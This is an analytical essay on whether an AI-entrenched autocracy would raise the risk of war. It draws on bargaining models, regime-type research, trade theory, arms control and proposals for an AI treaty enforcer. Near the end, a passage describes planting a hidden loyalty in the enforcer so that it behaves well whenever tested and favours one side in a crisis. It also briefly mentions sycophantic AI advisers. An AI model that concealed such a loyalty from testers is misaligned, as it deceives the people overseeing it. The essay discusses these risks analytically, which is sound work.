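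The disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is therefore mostly about whether leaders would believe in the danger early enough. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about the race to superintelligence in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But by joining a game about superintelligence, those players had already accepted that it was possible. Real leaders may need more convincing, though each impressive new AI system will make some of them easier to convince.

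A deliberate large-scale attack on the AI programme of a nuclear power still seems unlikely. Secret sabotage is much easier to imagine, because it takes fewer resources and the saboteurs can hope to stay unidentified. Mueller warns that something small can grow into a small war, and a small war into a big one, so failed sabotage may be more likely than a planned first strike to lead to great-power war.

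### An AI project and an entrenched regime are different targets

Most of this research is about stopping an AI project, which is a different task from stopping an autocracy. How much the tasks differ depends on when the rivals attack.

Before the regime is entrenched, a successful attack on its AI would keep it dependent on people who could still turn against it. Suppose a dictatorship has a 5 percent chance of collapsing from within each year, and sabotage delays its automation by three years. The regime then has about a 14 percent chance of collapsing during the delay. If the same sabotage comes after entrenchment has cut the annual chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of collapse over three years is only about 0.3 percent. An attack that late would do little to bring down the regime unless it also disabled the machines that keep the ruler in power.

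Overthrowing an entrenched regime would be much harder. The AI systems that police the country could be spread across thousands of sites, with copies in bunkers, and an invading army might have to defeat nearly all of them. A cyberattack that turned the police machines against the ruler or switched them off would take fewer resources, but it would have to succeed while the ruler could still order a nuclear launch. Rulers can survive the loss of a data centre, so they have reason to limit their response, but a ruler who faces death or prison has little reason for restraint.

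A rival that fears a breakthrough may think it has only months to act. Once the regime is secure and the balance of power has stopped shifting, rivals no longer have a strategic reason to hurry. They still have a moral reason, because people inside the country go on suffering while others wait. But anyone who argues for a war of liberation has to justify the risk of nuclear war without claiming that the chance to act is about to vanish.

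The best time for the free powers to attack would be early, while the autocracy's army and police still consisted mostly of people. But that is also when they would know least about the ruler's intentions. A government that buys AI for its police might be building a permanent dictatorship, or it might be doing what many other governments do. The ruler would have a strong reason to make the change look ordinary until it was complete.

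## Would an autocracy that cannot be overthrown be more or less warlike?

An autocrat who has removed nearly every threat at home is free to be either cautious or reckless abroad. The historical record cannot show which is more likely, because every past dictator could have been overthrown. But political scientists have compared how often different kinds of government get into conflicts, and some of the causes they propose for the differences would still operate in a state that AI protects from revolt.

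### Free countries and their enemies

Democracies very rarely fight wars against each other, a pattern that political scientists call the democratic peace. Hegre (2014) reviewed the research in *Democracy and Armed Conflict* and concluded that the pattern largely holds up. Critics answer that democracies have mostly had the same enemies, and that the effect disappears once a statistical model accounts for this. But by one estimate, a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to explain the pattern away. The dispute matters little here, because an entrenched AI autocracy would give the free powers a common enemy.

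The democratic peace does not extend to pairs of one democracy and one dictatorship. Gartzke and Weisiger cite substantial evidence that these mixed pairs get into disputes much more often than pairs with the same kind of government, though they think the difference may change over time. Some such difference must exist if democracies avoid fighting each other but still fight as often as other countries. Suppose there are 10 democracies and 30 autocracies, and democracies never fight each other. For the average democracy to fight as often as the average autocracy, a mixed pair must be 45 percent more likely to fight than a pair of autocracies.

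Some of this excess comes from alliances. *The Hazard of War* (Raknerud and Hegre, 1997) found that democracies' tendency to join each other's wars is much stronger than their tendency not to fight each other. If a dictatorship attacks one democracy and four more come to its aid, the data show five mixed pairs at war, although only one war began. An AI autocracy would therefore have reason to expect several free powers to fight it together. Facing such a coalition should make its ruler more careful, but the coalition would also make any war larger.

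### Dictators whom nobody can remove

Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) compares how often different kinds of dictatorship start international conflicts. In some, regime insiders can punish a leader for a foolish war. When those insiders are civilians, who tend to be sceptical of using force, Weeks finds that the regimes are no more belligerent overall than democracies. The Soviet leadership after Stalin is an example. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, two years after he gambled on putting missiles in Cuba, and his foreign adventures were among their complaints.

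Military officers are more willing to use force, so a junta restrains its leader less. In a personalist dictatorship, where one person dominates the regime, no group can reliably restrain or remove the ruler. Weeks adds that the people who come to lead these regimes tend to have traits that make them more likely to use force.

Reiter and Stam (2003), in *Identifying the Culprit*, examined whether personalist dictators or democracies start the disputes between them. Earlier researchers had found that these pairs were especially prone to disputes and blamed the democracies, but had not recorded which side moved first. Reiter and Stam did, and found that the dictators were more likely to challenge the democracies than the democracies were to challenge them. The same was true of military and single-party regimes.

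These findings are about how often states start disputes, which can be as small as a threat or a show of force and mostly never become wars. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because countries with dangerous neighbours are more likely to end up under military rule. In one analysis, the link between military rule and starting conflicts vanished once the model accounted for threats to a country's territory. There was also some evidence that civilian dictatorships were more aggressive than military ones. This weakens Weeks's claim about juntas more than her claim about personalist rulers, but the second claim could have a similar problem, since a dangerous neighbourhood might also help one man to concentrate power.

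An entrenched AI autocracy under a single ruler would be the most extreme form of personalist dictatorship. The lack of restraint would carry over almost by definition, because the ruler wouldn't need colleagues and so wouldn't have to listen to them. The selection of violent personalities is less certain to carry over. It would apply to a ruler who took power by violence, but perhaps not to an elected president or the head of an AI company who took over by other means. An AI system that inherited the state would not have come through a power struggle.

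In the data, it is also hard to separate the effects of being unrestrained from the effects of fearing overthrow. The personalist dictators were unrestrained, but most of them also had coups and revolts to worry about, and some of their aggression may have come from that fear. An entrenched autocrat would be unrestrained with much less of that fear, and no regime in the data had that combination.

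Stalin and Mao are probably the closest cases, since both dominated a great power. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and lifted the blockade the next year without a war. He approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 and secretly sent pilots, but kept Soviet ground troops out. Mao sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to fight the Americans in Korea, although the United States had nuclear weapons and China did not. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that such rulers take large risks and don't reliably avoid fighting a nuclear power.

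### Gambling with other people's losses

One reason an unrestrained ruler might choose war is that other people would bear the losses. In the earlier bargaining example, state A would win a war with probability 0.6 and each side would suffer losses worth 0.1, so any settlement that gave A between 0.5 and 0.7 was better for both sides than war. If A's ruler personally feels only a fifth of his country's losses, he will hold out for at least 0.58. The range of acceptable settlements shrinks from 0.2 to 0.12 but doesn't close, because the other side still wants to avoid its own losses.

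Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, show how it can close. They define a leader's political bias as

B = share of the country's gains from war ÷ share of its losses.

A ruler who would keep 20 percent of what his country wins and bear 5 percent of what it loses has a bias of 4. A leader whose interests match the country's has a bias of 1. In their model, war costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, and the winner then takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. A ruler with a probability p of winning wants war if

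B × p × G × rival's wealth > [C + (1 − p) × G] × own country's wealth.

The right side includes what the enemy would take after a defeat, so a biased ruler discounts the losses from defeat as well as from destruction. This is why the bargaining range can disappear.

Suppose the two countries are equally rich and equally likely to win a war. War destroys a tenth of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 60 percent of the loser's. The rival's leader has no bias. The payments in the table are percentages of one country's wealth.

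| Ruler's bias | Smallest payment the ruler would accept for peace | Largest payment the rival would make |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None needed | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% |

With a bias of 4, the ruler wants more than peace is worth to the rival, so they fight even though each knows exactly how strong the other is.

The result changes when war is very destructive. If the odds are even, the rival is unbiased, and each side's losses from the fighting are more than half of what the winner takes, some payment will satisfy the ruler, however biased he is. A nuclear war would easily meet the condition on losses. If it destroyed 90 percent of each country and the winner could take the remaining 10 percent, a ruler who was offered no payment would want war only if his bias were above 19. So political bias is more likely to cause a limited war than a deliberate nuclear one.

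Payments can secure peace only if the ruler keeps to the deal after taking them and they benefit him in the way that conquest would. A tribute of computer chips might do that for a ruler who wants wealth, but it would be a poor substitute for victory to one who wants glory. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to a leader who stays in power for a long time, and finds that war sometimes comes only after a substantial delay. Thirty years of peace would then be weaker evidence of a ruler's intentions than they might appear.

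Elected leaders can also be biased in either direction. One who expects to lose office after a defeat will weigh losses too heavily and so be more peaceful than the country's interests require. Jackson and Morelli suggest that checks and balances keep most democratic leaders' bias close to 1, which could explain the democratic peace without appealing to shared values. Their survey of the field, *The Reasons for Wars* (2009), describes work by Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi in which the peace holds between democratic leaders who face re-election, while those in a final term can behave more like autocrats.

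An AI autocrat's bias toward war would depend on the ratio of his share of the gains to his share of the losses. He could own most of the automated economy, which would give him a large share of any gains, and he would lose little from his citizens' deaths if machines did their jobs. But he would also bear most of the economic losses, which would lower the ratio. A ruler who owned everything would bear all of a war's material losses. The danger is a ruler who counts what he conquers as his own gain but ignores the damage, and neither wealth nor AI determines whether he thinks that way.

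### Armies that cannot refuse

Rulers who wanted to go to war have needed people willing to fight. Moritz von Knebel argues in *Tearing at the Seams* (2026) that this need helped create modern democracy. Governments found it easier to raise mass armies when they gave political rights to the men they recruited, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws passed around the time of major wars. If machines replace soldiers, rulers no longer have to offer political rights in return for military service.

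Soldiers can also stop a war by refusing to continue it. In October 1918, when Germany had already lost, its naval commanders planned a last battle against the British fleet. Sailors refused to put to sea, and their mutiny grew into a revolution that brought down the Kaiser within two weeks. An automated fleet would have followed the order, so automation removes one of the few practical limits on an entrenched autocrat's ability to start or prolong a hopeless war.

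The change would affect democracies too. According to research that von Knebel cites, democracies tend to win their wars partly because they choose them carefully. Opponents of a war can speak against it, and voters can punish a leader who loses. Both checks are probably weaker when no citizen is at risk. NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo lasted 78 days without an allied combat death, and the alliance probably would not have stayed together as easily if thousands of its soldiers had been dying.

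In Jackson and Morelli's model, a mild bias becomes more dangerous when war is less destructive. A ruler with a bias of 2 can barely reach a deal with a rival if war would destroy a tenth of each country. If automation halves that destruction, no deal is possible, because the ruler will demand at least 12.5 percent of the rival's wealth and the rival will pay at most 5 percent.

Replacing soldiers with robots reduces deaths only while the fighting stays between robots. A nuclear exchange would kill just as many civilians. The main effect would therefore be to make governments more willing to start a small war or send forces into a crisis, believing that nobody will die, even though a small war can still escalate. On the other hand, a government could more easily let the matter drop after losing an empty ship than after losing one with 300 sailors aboard, which would bring public fury and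 demands for revenge.

### One ruler and his advisers

A personalist ruler often makes decisions based on bad information because the people around him are afraid. Stalin received dozens of warnings that Germany would invade in June 1941 and rejected them. Intelligence officials who knew what he wanted to hear helped him dismiss the warnings, because he had killed many of their predecessors and they were afraid to be candid.

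AI advisers could make such an autocracy more or less warlike. Von Knebel lists poor information and poor decisions among the traditional weaknesses of autocracy, and thinks advanced AI could reduce them. A model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gives a theoretical reason to agree. In it, an adviser shares more information the closer his goals are to those of the person he advises. Human ministers have careers, factions and families to protect, whereas an AI system that shared the ruler's goals and had no fear of execution would have little reason to hide a failed weapons test.

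But an adviser that shares the ruler's goals is different from one that wants to please him. Developers already struggle with chatbots that agree too readily with their users, and a dictator who rewarded agreement could end up with a highly capable adviser whose advice was useless. He would also choose how the system was trained, and he might treat unwelcome advice as disloyalty and train the system to stop giving it. Nobody has studied how AI advice affects a dictator's decisions about war, so it is unclear which tendency would be stronger.

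An AI that cannot disobey may advise an autocrat better than his officials did, but it can only warn him. Officials could refuse his orders or even remove him, as Khrushchev's colleagues did. Losing this check matters most in a short crisis, when a ruler who is angry, ill or drunk may have to decide within minutes. An autocrat could restrain himself by requiring several AI systems to agree before a launch. But the rule would work only if he could not cancel it during the crisis, and someone who has spent his life removing limits on his power would probably be reluctant to accept that.

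### What a secure ruler no longer needs

Some of the usual motives for war come from weakness at home, and an entrenched autocrat would have little of that weakness. The clearest case is diversionary war, which leaders start to win support or distract from domestic trouble. In 1982, Argentina's military junta faced an economic crisis and large protests. It invaded the Falkland Islands three days after one of the biggest protests, and crowds came out to cheer. The junta's leader fell from power within days of losing the war. A ruler with automated police would not need to take that risk.

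Democracies would still have this motive. In a 1995 model by Gregory Hess and Athanasios Orphanides, which Marginal Revolution's *War Politics* (2004) explains, voters care about how well a president manages the economy and conducts wars. A president with a strong economy can win re-election without proving anything else, but one with a weak economy needs a chance to show his ability in war. Hess and Orphanides found that the United States started or escalated a conflict in more than 60 percent of the years in which a president seeking re-election faced a weak economy, and in about 30 percent of other years. This evidence covers one country over a few decades, and most of the conflicts were with much weaker states. A president who wanted an easy victory would be unlikely to choose a nuclear-armed superpower, but a show of toughness toward the autocracy might look safe and popular, and it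 could lead to war.

The freedom of neighbouring countries may also give an autocrat a reason to fight them, if Caplan is right that the example of free countries weakened faith in communism. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he worries so much about world government partly because its subjects would have no other country to compare it with. According to 80,000 Hours, he has estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

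A ruler who accepted Caplan's argument might want to destroy the free world before it corrupted his own. The communist states mostly chose less drastic remedies. More than two and a half million East Germans left for the West between 1949 and 1961, and their government responded by building the Berlin Wall. The Soviet Union jammed foreign radio stations. AI would make censorship far more thorough, and once machines had replaced the officials whose belief in the regime mattered, people's beliefs would matter less. The motive to silence free neighbours therefore seems to weaken as the regime becomes entrenched and stops depending on people. The beliefs of the ruler's inner circle or an heir would still matter, because they could look abroad and decide to change the system.

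A ruler who expects to stay in power longer also has more to lose from a war. A dictator with a 5 percent chance of falling each year can expect to rule for about 20 years, so a war with a one in ten chance of ending his rule shortens his expected time in power by two years. If his annual risk is only 0.1 percent, he can expect to rule for 1,000 years, and the same war shortens that by 100.

This argument fails if rival powers are the main remaining threat to the autocrat. Suppose his annual risk of losing power is 0.1 percent from inside and 1 percent from abroad. He can then expect to rule for about 91 years. Winning a war would end the foreign risk and raise that to 1,000 years, while losing would end his rule at once. If he cares only about the length of his reign, he should fight whenever his chance of winning is above 9 percent. If the foreign risk is only 0.01 percent a year, he can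 expect about 909 years without a war, so he should fight only if his chance of winning is above 91 percent.

Few people care as much about the year 2900 as about next year. If the ruler in the more dangerous case values each year 5 percent less than the one before, he needs an 84 percent chance of winning before war looks attractive. A comfortable, impatient autocrat may therefore be a safer neighbour than one who cares about the distant future. The most dangerous ruler might be an AI successor built to pursue its founder's goals for ever, if those goals included ending free societies. Jackson and Morelli's survey similarly distinguishes a leader who chooses among options from one who believes he is only carrying out a higher being's orders, with whom no bargain is possible.

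Entrenchment would remove several common reasons for small, foolish wars, but also most of the people who could prevent a large one. The autocracy might therefore get into fewer conflicts than an ordinary personalist dictatorship, yet be more dangerous in the rare crisis that threatened its survival. This judgement is inferred from the causes behind the patterns in the data, because the data include no regime that could not be overthrown.

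### Wars of liberation

The free powers might attack the autocracy because they hate the kind of regime it is. The political scientist Madison Schramm has written a book about why the forces that keep democracies at peace with each other don't stop them from attacking dictators. As Dan Reiter summarises it, democratic leaders in a conflict with a personalist dictator fall back on mental shortcuts to understand him, and their identity as liberal democrats leads them to see him as a threat. Anger strengthens both tendencies. In statistical tests, Schramm finds that liberal democracies are particularly likely to start using force against personalist dictatorships.

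This is close to the opposite of what Reiter and Stam found in 2003. The results may differ partly because Schramm looks at crises and wars as well as disputes, and at liberal democracies in particular. Until someone reconciles the two studies, the safest assumption is that either side could start a conflict.

Schramm's case studies include the Suez crisis of 1956, when British Prime Minister Anthony Eden compared Egypt's President Nasser to the fascist dictators of the 1930s and joined an attack on Egypt. But the United States, also a liberal democracy, forced Britain to withdraw. In the same weeks, Soviet tanks crushed a popular uprising in Hungary. Western leaders were appalled, but none of them sent troops, because the Soviet Union, unlike Egypt, had nuclear weapons. Liberal anger seems to have had much more influence when a war looked winnable.

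An entrenched AI autocracy would provoke that anger for longer than the Soviet Union did, and outsiders could not hope that its people might eventually free themselves. The free powers would also have some selfish reasons to avoid war. Jackson and Morelli's survey describes Fearon's argument that voters in a rich democracy should oppose conquering a poorer country, because its people would eventually get the vote and could demand a share of the wealth. Liberators don't have to annex the country they free, but they would probably have to pay to rebuild it.

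Voters in a free country may nevertheless want a leader who seems eager to fight, even if they don't want a war. In Jackson and Morelli's model, when countries can avoid war by making concessions, at least one of them does better by choosing a leader biased toward war, because the other side will concede more to keep the peace. When the two countries choose their leaders without knowing how strong the other will be, the model predicts that this sometimes ends in war.

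## Could trade, reassurance and arms agreements keep the peace?

Voters who choose a hawkish leader often want better terms rather than a war, and the two sides might reach acceptable terms by other means. They could trade, so that each would lose more by fighting. They could also try to convince each other that neither plans to attack, or sign agreements that limit weapons and AI. Most of these measures don't solve the commitment problem, because a side that grows stronger can still break its promises. One speculative proposal would address that problem directly by having the two sides build an AI system together to enforce a deal.

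### Trade and the expectation of trade

The usual argument for trade is that it gives each side more to lose from war. In the earlier bargaining example, each side lost 0.1 of the value in dispute by fighting, so the range of settlements that both preferred to war was 0.2 wide. If war also ended trade worth 0.05 to each side, the range would grow to 0.3.

The standard counter-example to the idea that trade prevents war is 1914. Britain was Germany's largest export market, and the two countries went to war anyway. A few years earlier, Norman Angell had argued in *The Great Illusion* that conquest was no longer profitable, and after the war began he was widely seen as naive. This was a little unfair, because he had said that a war would ruin the winners too, not that it was impossible.

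Statistical studies haven't settled whether trade keeps the peace. Bruce Russett and John Oneal's *Triangulating Peace* (2001) found that countries that trade more fight less, while Katherine Barbieri's *The Liberal Illusion* (2002) found that closely interdependent countries had more disputes.

Dale Copeland offers a way to reconcile such results in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that leaders care less about how much they trade now than about how much they expect to trade later. A country that depends on imports gains from them while they last, but a cut-off would leave it worse off than if it had never relied on them. Suppose trade is worth 10 to a country and losing it would cost 30. If its leaders think trade is 90 percent likely to continue, its expected value is

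0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6.

If leaders think trade is only 50 percent likely to continue, the expected value is −10, or −20 for a country twice as dependent. Dependence therefore encourages peace when leaders expect trade to continue and war when they doubt it will.

Japan in 1941 fits this theory well. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer, and Japan attacked in December. Copeland also applies the theory to 1914, arguing that German leaders feared losing access to markets and raw materials that rival empires controlled. That fear is hard to separate from the fear of Russian military power that his earlier book emphasised.

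### What automated economies would still need

The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little and never fought a direct war, so trade isn't necessary for peace between nuclear powers. An entrenched AI autocracy and its rivals might also trade very little. Much trade today exists because labour is cheaper in some countries than in others, and robots would remove most of that difference. A bloc with enough land, energy and minerals could then make nearly everything for itself. It might still gain from buying some things abroad, but it would lose less if that trade stopped.

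In Copeland's theory, that would weaken one reason for peace and one reason for war. The dangerous period would come earlier, while one side still needed the other's chips or minerals and expected to lose them.

The United States and China are easing trade in non-strategic goods while tightening limits on advanced chips, although neither country is an entrenched AI autocracy. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two leaders' meetings earlier this year produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of trade and extended a tariff truce to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the goods covered are non-strategic, such as farm products and consumer goods. In the week of the leaders' November meeting, the US Commerce Department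 further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in other countries that Chinese companies could rent remotely.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States wants to "de-risk", not decouple. He also said China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own chips. Copeland's theory would predict this of a country that expects more restrictions. An embargo will hurt China less once it can make good chips, but Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind.

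Free powers would face a harder choice over whether to sell chips to an AI autocracy. Selling them would help the autocracy automate its army and police, and could bring on the shift in power that the free powers fear. Refusing would show the ruler that his supply depends on his enemies, and might give him a reason to seize the factories. A steady trade in food and medicines avoids this dilemma, but gives neither side much reason to hold back in a serious crisis.

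### How a strong state could show restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive advantage. They identify two obstacles. First, a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may look trivial once AI has multiplied its wealth and power. Second, a government's intentions may change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

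An example shows why the first obstacle is so serious. Suppose dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 20 in a preventive war. A restrained government would sacrifice up to 20 to prevent the war. An aggressive government would sacrifice up to 120, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to dominate. A rival therefore can't tell from a sacrifice which kind of government made it. Patell and Guest conclude that a state can't reassure a rival by accepting losses, either now or spread over later years, if it bears those losses whatever it does.

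The penalty has to depend on how the state behaves. A public promise meets this condition because breaking it damages the state's reputation, but in this example the damage would have to be at least 100. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a state that dominated the world might not need a good reputation. If the penalty were high enough, though, even an aggressive government would keep its word, so rivals wouldn't have to find out whether the government was aggressive.

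Losing a deposit would be a more concrete penalty. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Because the chips could be used where they are, no one would have to decide when to return them. With a deposit that has to be returned, an aggressive state could wait until it got the deposit back and then strike. But the deposit might be too small to matter, or the depositor might be strong enough to take it back by force. Patell and Guest suggest that prized historical artefacts might hold their value better, because AI could make most goods more abundant.

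Their other approach is to make an attack impossible, or nearly so. A government could build AI that lacks dangerous abilities or refuses to help dominate other countries. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably, and an AI that did refuse might still help invent a useful weapon or build a more obedient successor. Rivals would also have to be sure the government had no second, secret system, which would probably require tracking large numbers of chips.

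"Active shields" would apply the same idea to weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack. They would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the arsenal, and each side would look for ways to fool them. Building a missile that disables itself on entering the other country's airspace would be easier than building one that can recognise aggression. A switch could also automatically cut power to military data centres if their owner struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a legal version of this, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted otherwise. With a physical switch, a false alarm could disarm a country that had done nothing wrong.

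The measures available today are much weaker. They include regular diplomacy, respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that set out how AI models should behave, officials with a record of restraint, and more power for Congress over decisions to use force. One proposed war powers law covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not apply to an AI-run first strike, which could end within a week and involve no service members. More oversight of secret weapons programmes could backfire by alerting rivals that new weapons were coming.

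Weak measures may still be enough if rivals are unsure that the other state will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a rival rates the harm from domination at 100 and the harm from a preventive war at 30, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 percent. If it is certain that the other state will gain the advantage, it will hold off only if it thinks the chance of abuse is no more than 30 percent. If it thinks the advantage is only 50 percent likely, it will hold off even if it thinks the chance of abuse is 60 percent. Patell and Guest add that reassurance may only have to last until the rival catches up.

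The free powers could use all of these measures. Nobody at home can punish an entrenched AI autocrat for breaking a promise, so he would have to rely on deposits and technical limits, which are the least developed and most expensive options. He might also reassure foreigners by leaving parts of his AI system exposed to attack, but that could let them overthrow him.

### Staying close instead of promising restraint

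Mazarr proposes a strategy that depends less on one strong state's good behaviour. He calls it Resilient Equilibrium and offers it as an alternative to threats of sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate on shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Each would watch the other's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would make its society hard to cripple, with better cybersecurity, dispersed data centres and plans to keep working during disruption.

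Patell and Guest consider the case where one country has already pulled ahead, whereas Mazarr tries to prevent that. His approach, resilience, looks safer because it works even if neither side trusts the other's promises. It also avoids a problem that Karl Mueller raises in the volume by Kreps and colleagues: a state cannot protect itself as well as possible and also reassure its rivals by remaining vulnerable. A backup power grid, for example, protects its users without threatening anyone abroad.

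Mazarr's strategy depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. He accepts that a single clear threshold that left one side facing strategic defeat could change everything. Like other plans to make sabotage fail, his strategy would also protect the autocrat. The autocrat would have less reason to attack the free powers, but they would give up much of their chance to free his subjects.

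### Inspections that reveal too much

An arms agreement could hold back the shift in power itself, provided that each side could check that the other was complying. Such agreements have been rare, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may help their government attack. An agreement is possible only if

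inspection needed to catch cheating < inspection a state can safely allow.

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors needed to go almost anywhere in Iraq to be sure that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons, but the security services that guarded the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam himself. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services, so his fear of spies was justified. Free countries worry about inspections too. In the 1980s the United States demanded inspections anywhere in the Soviet Union to verify a treaty on medium-range missiles. When Mikhail Gorbachev seemed willing to accept, American officials backed away from the demand because they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own secret facilities.

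Nuclear agreements have sometimes worked because nuclear technology is fairly easy to isolate, so an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI lacks both features that make this possible. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, and AI runs through so much of the economy and the armed forces that inspecting it could expose both. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. An AI system that plans deliveries might also plan an invasion, and inspectors may only be able to find out by examining code and data that the owner has good reason to hide.

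The boundary between civilian and military technology may not be fixed. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. Nobody made this change to help inspectors, but it made missiles and space rockets easier to tell apart.

Vaynman and Volpe want governments to create such a difference for AI on purpose. Leading states and companies would form a cartel whose members put digital marks on military AI, run it on separate hardware and networks, and build it so that people can follow its reasoning. Members would audit one another and sell advanced military AI only to countries that followed the rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports, similarly kept India out of the market for sensitive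 technology until 2008. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid being shut out. American chemical firms supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year.

The cartel's basic weakness is that a mark can prove a system is military, but the absence of one doesn't prove it is civilian. A cheating state would leave its most dangerous AI unmarked, and inspectors would again have to look everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe recognise part of this problem. They say the cartel can work only if no member can keep a secret lead for long, cheating brings only a limited advantage, and the first state to reach AGI can't use it to eliminate its enemies. Preventive war is also least tempting under these conditions, so the cartel might reduce tensions in a rivalry that is already calm but not help much in a dangerous one.

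Better inspection tools could let more agreements satisfy Coe and Vaynman's condition. In the 1990s American and Russian scientists began designing devices that would measure a nuclear warhead and show only a green or red light, so that inspectors would learn whether the warhead was genuine but not how it worked. An AI inspector might do the same for a data centre by reading all the code, reporting only whether the owner was complying, and then erasing what it had learned. Both sides would first have to trust the inspector, and it couldn't examine undeclared data centres.

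### Where American and Chinese talks stand

In late 2026 the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are a long way from limiting each other's systems. In September, Bessent proposed that they warn each other about serious AI incidents, and the talks left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Later that month the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods of testing AI models as well as the alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would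 staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

At Shenzhen, China and the United States agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", and President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). President Trump opposed global rules for AI, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, AsiaOne reports.

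That commitment would presumably cover a nuclear launch, although Bessent didn't mention nuclear command. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise comes with any known means of checking it. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation counts as "involved", and a foreign government could hardly find out whether he ever refuses.

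These agreements are most useful for preventing accidents and misunderstandings, which both governments want to avoid. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaties limiting nuclear arms nine years later. An alert channel could likewise lead to arms limits, but AI may change the balance of power in much less than nine years.

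### An enforcer that both sides build

States have no court that can enforce their deals, but AI might let them build one. Finnveden and colleagues argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry out its agreed purpose for an extremely long time. In a divided world, that purpose could be limited to protecting borders and stopping either side from building weapons that could disarm the other.

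The earlier bargaining model gives a rough idea of how much power an enforcer would need. Suppose war destroys a fifth of everything, each side values next year 90 percent as much as this year, and the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.5. War now is worth 0.56 of the prewar total each year to the declining side and 0.24 to the rising side. Both would therefore prefer to war a permanent deal that gave the declining side any share between 0.56 and 0.76. They cannot secure such a deal on their own, because the rising side could later use its new strength to push the other's share down to 0.4.

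If the deal sets the share at 0.56, breaking it would gain the rising side 0.16 of the pie a year, or 1.6 pies in total. An enforcer that could take away more than 1.6 pies would make the deal hold. A large enough deposit of chips might be sufficient, and the enforcer wouldn't need the power to conquer either state.

If the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.01, the deal has to give it at least 0.4 of the pie each year, and the rising side would gain almost 4 pies by breaking the deal. A state that strong might also seize the deposit or destroy the enforcer. The two sides would therefore have to set up the enforcer while they were still close in power, and give it control of assets that neither could quickly replace.

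Both sides would also have to inspect everything that went into the enforcer, including its chips and training data, and vet the people who worked on it. Either side could try to plant a hidden loyalty, so that the system behaved fairly for years and then favored that side in a crisis. Testing might not reveal this, since the system could behave well whenever it was tested. The side with better AI would be better at both hiding and detecting such a loyalty, so the weaker side would have reason to distrust even a test that found nothing. Each side could build its own enforcer and require both systems to agree before any punishment, but then a single disloyal system could block every punishment.

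An enforcer strong enough to punish two great powers would be dangerous if its goals differed from those its builders intended. Its designers could limit this danger by giving it only the power to withhold resources, such as chips or electricity, and no weapons. They would also have to decide who could change its rules. If nobody could, a mistake in the treaty might last for centuries. If changes needed both sides' consent, an immortal autocrat could block them for as long as he ruled.

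The transition to an AI enforcer could itself fail. In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a United States plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. No great power could have vetoed punishment for a violation, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. The builders of an AI enforcer would face the same dispute over who gives up what first. They could reduce the risk by starting with a system that only monitored, then giving it control of a few assets at a time.

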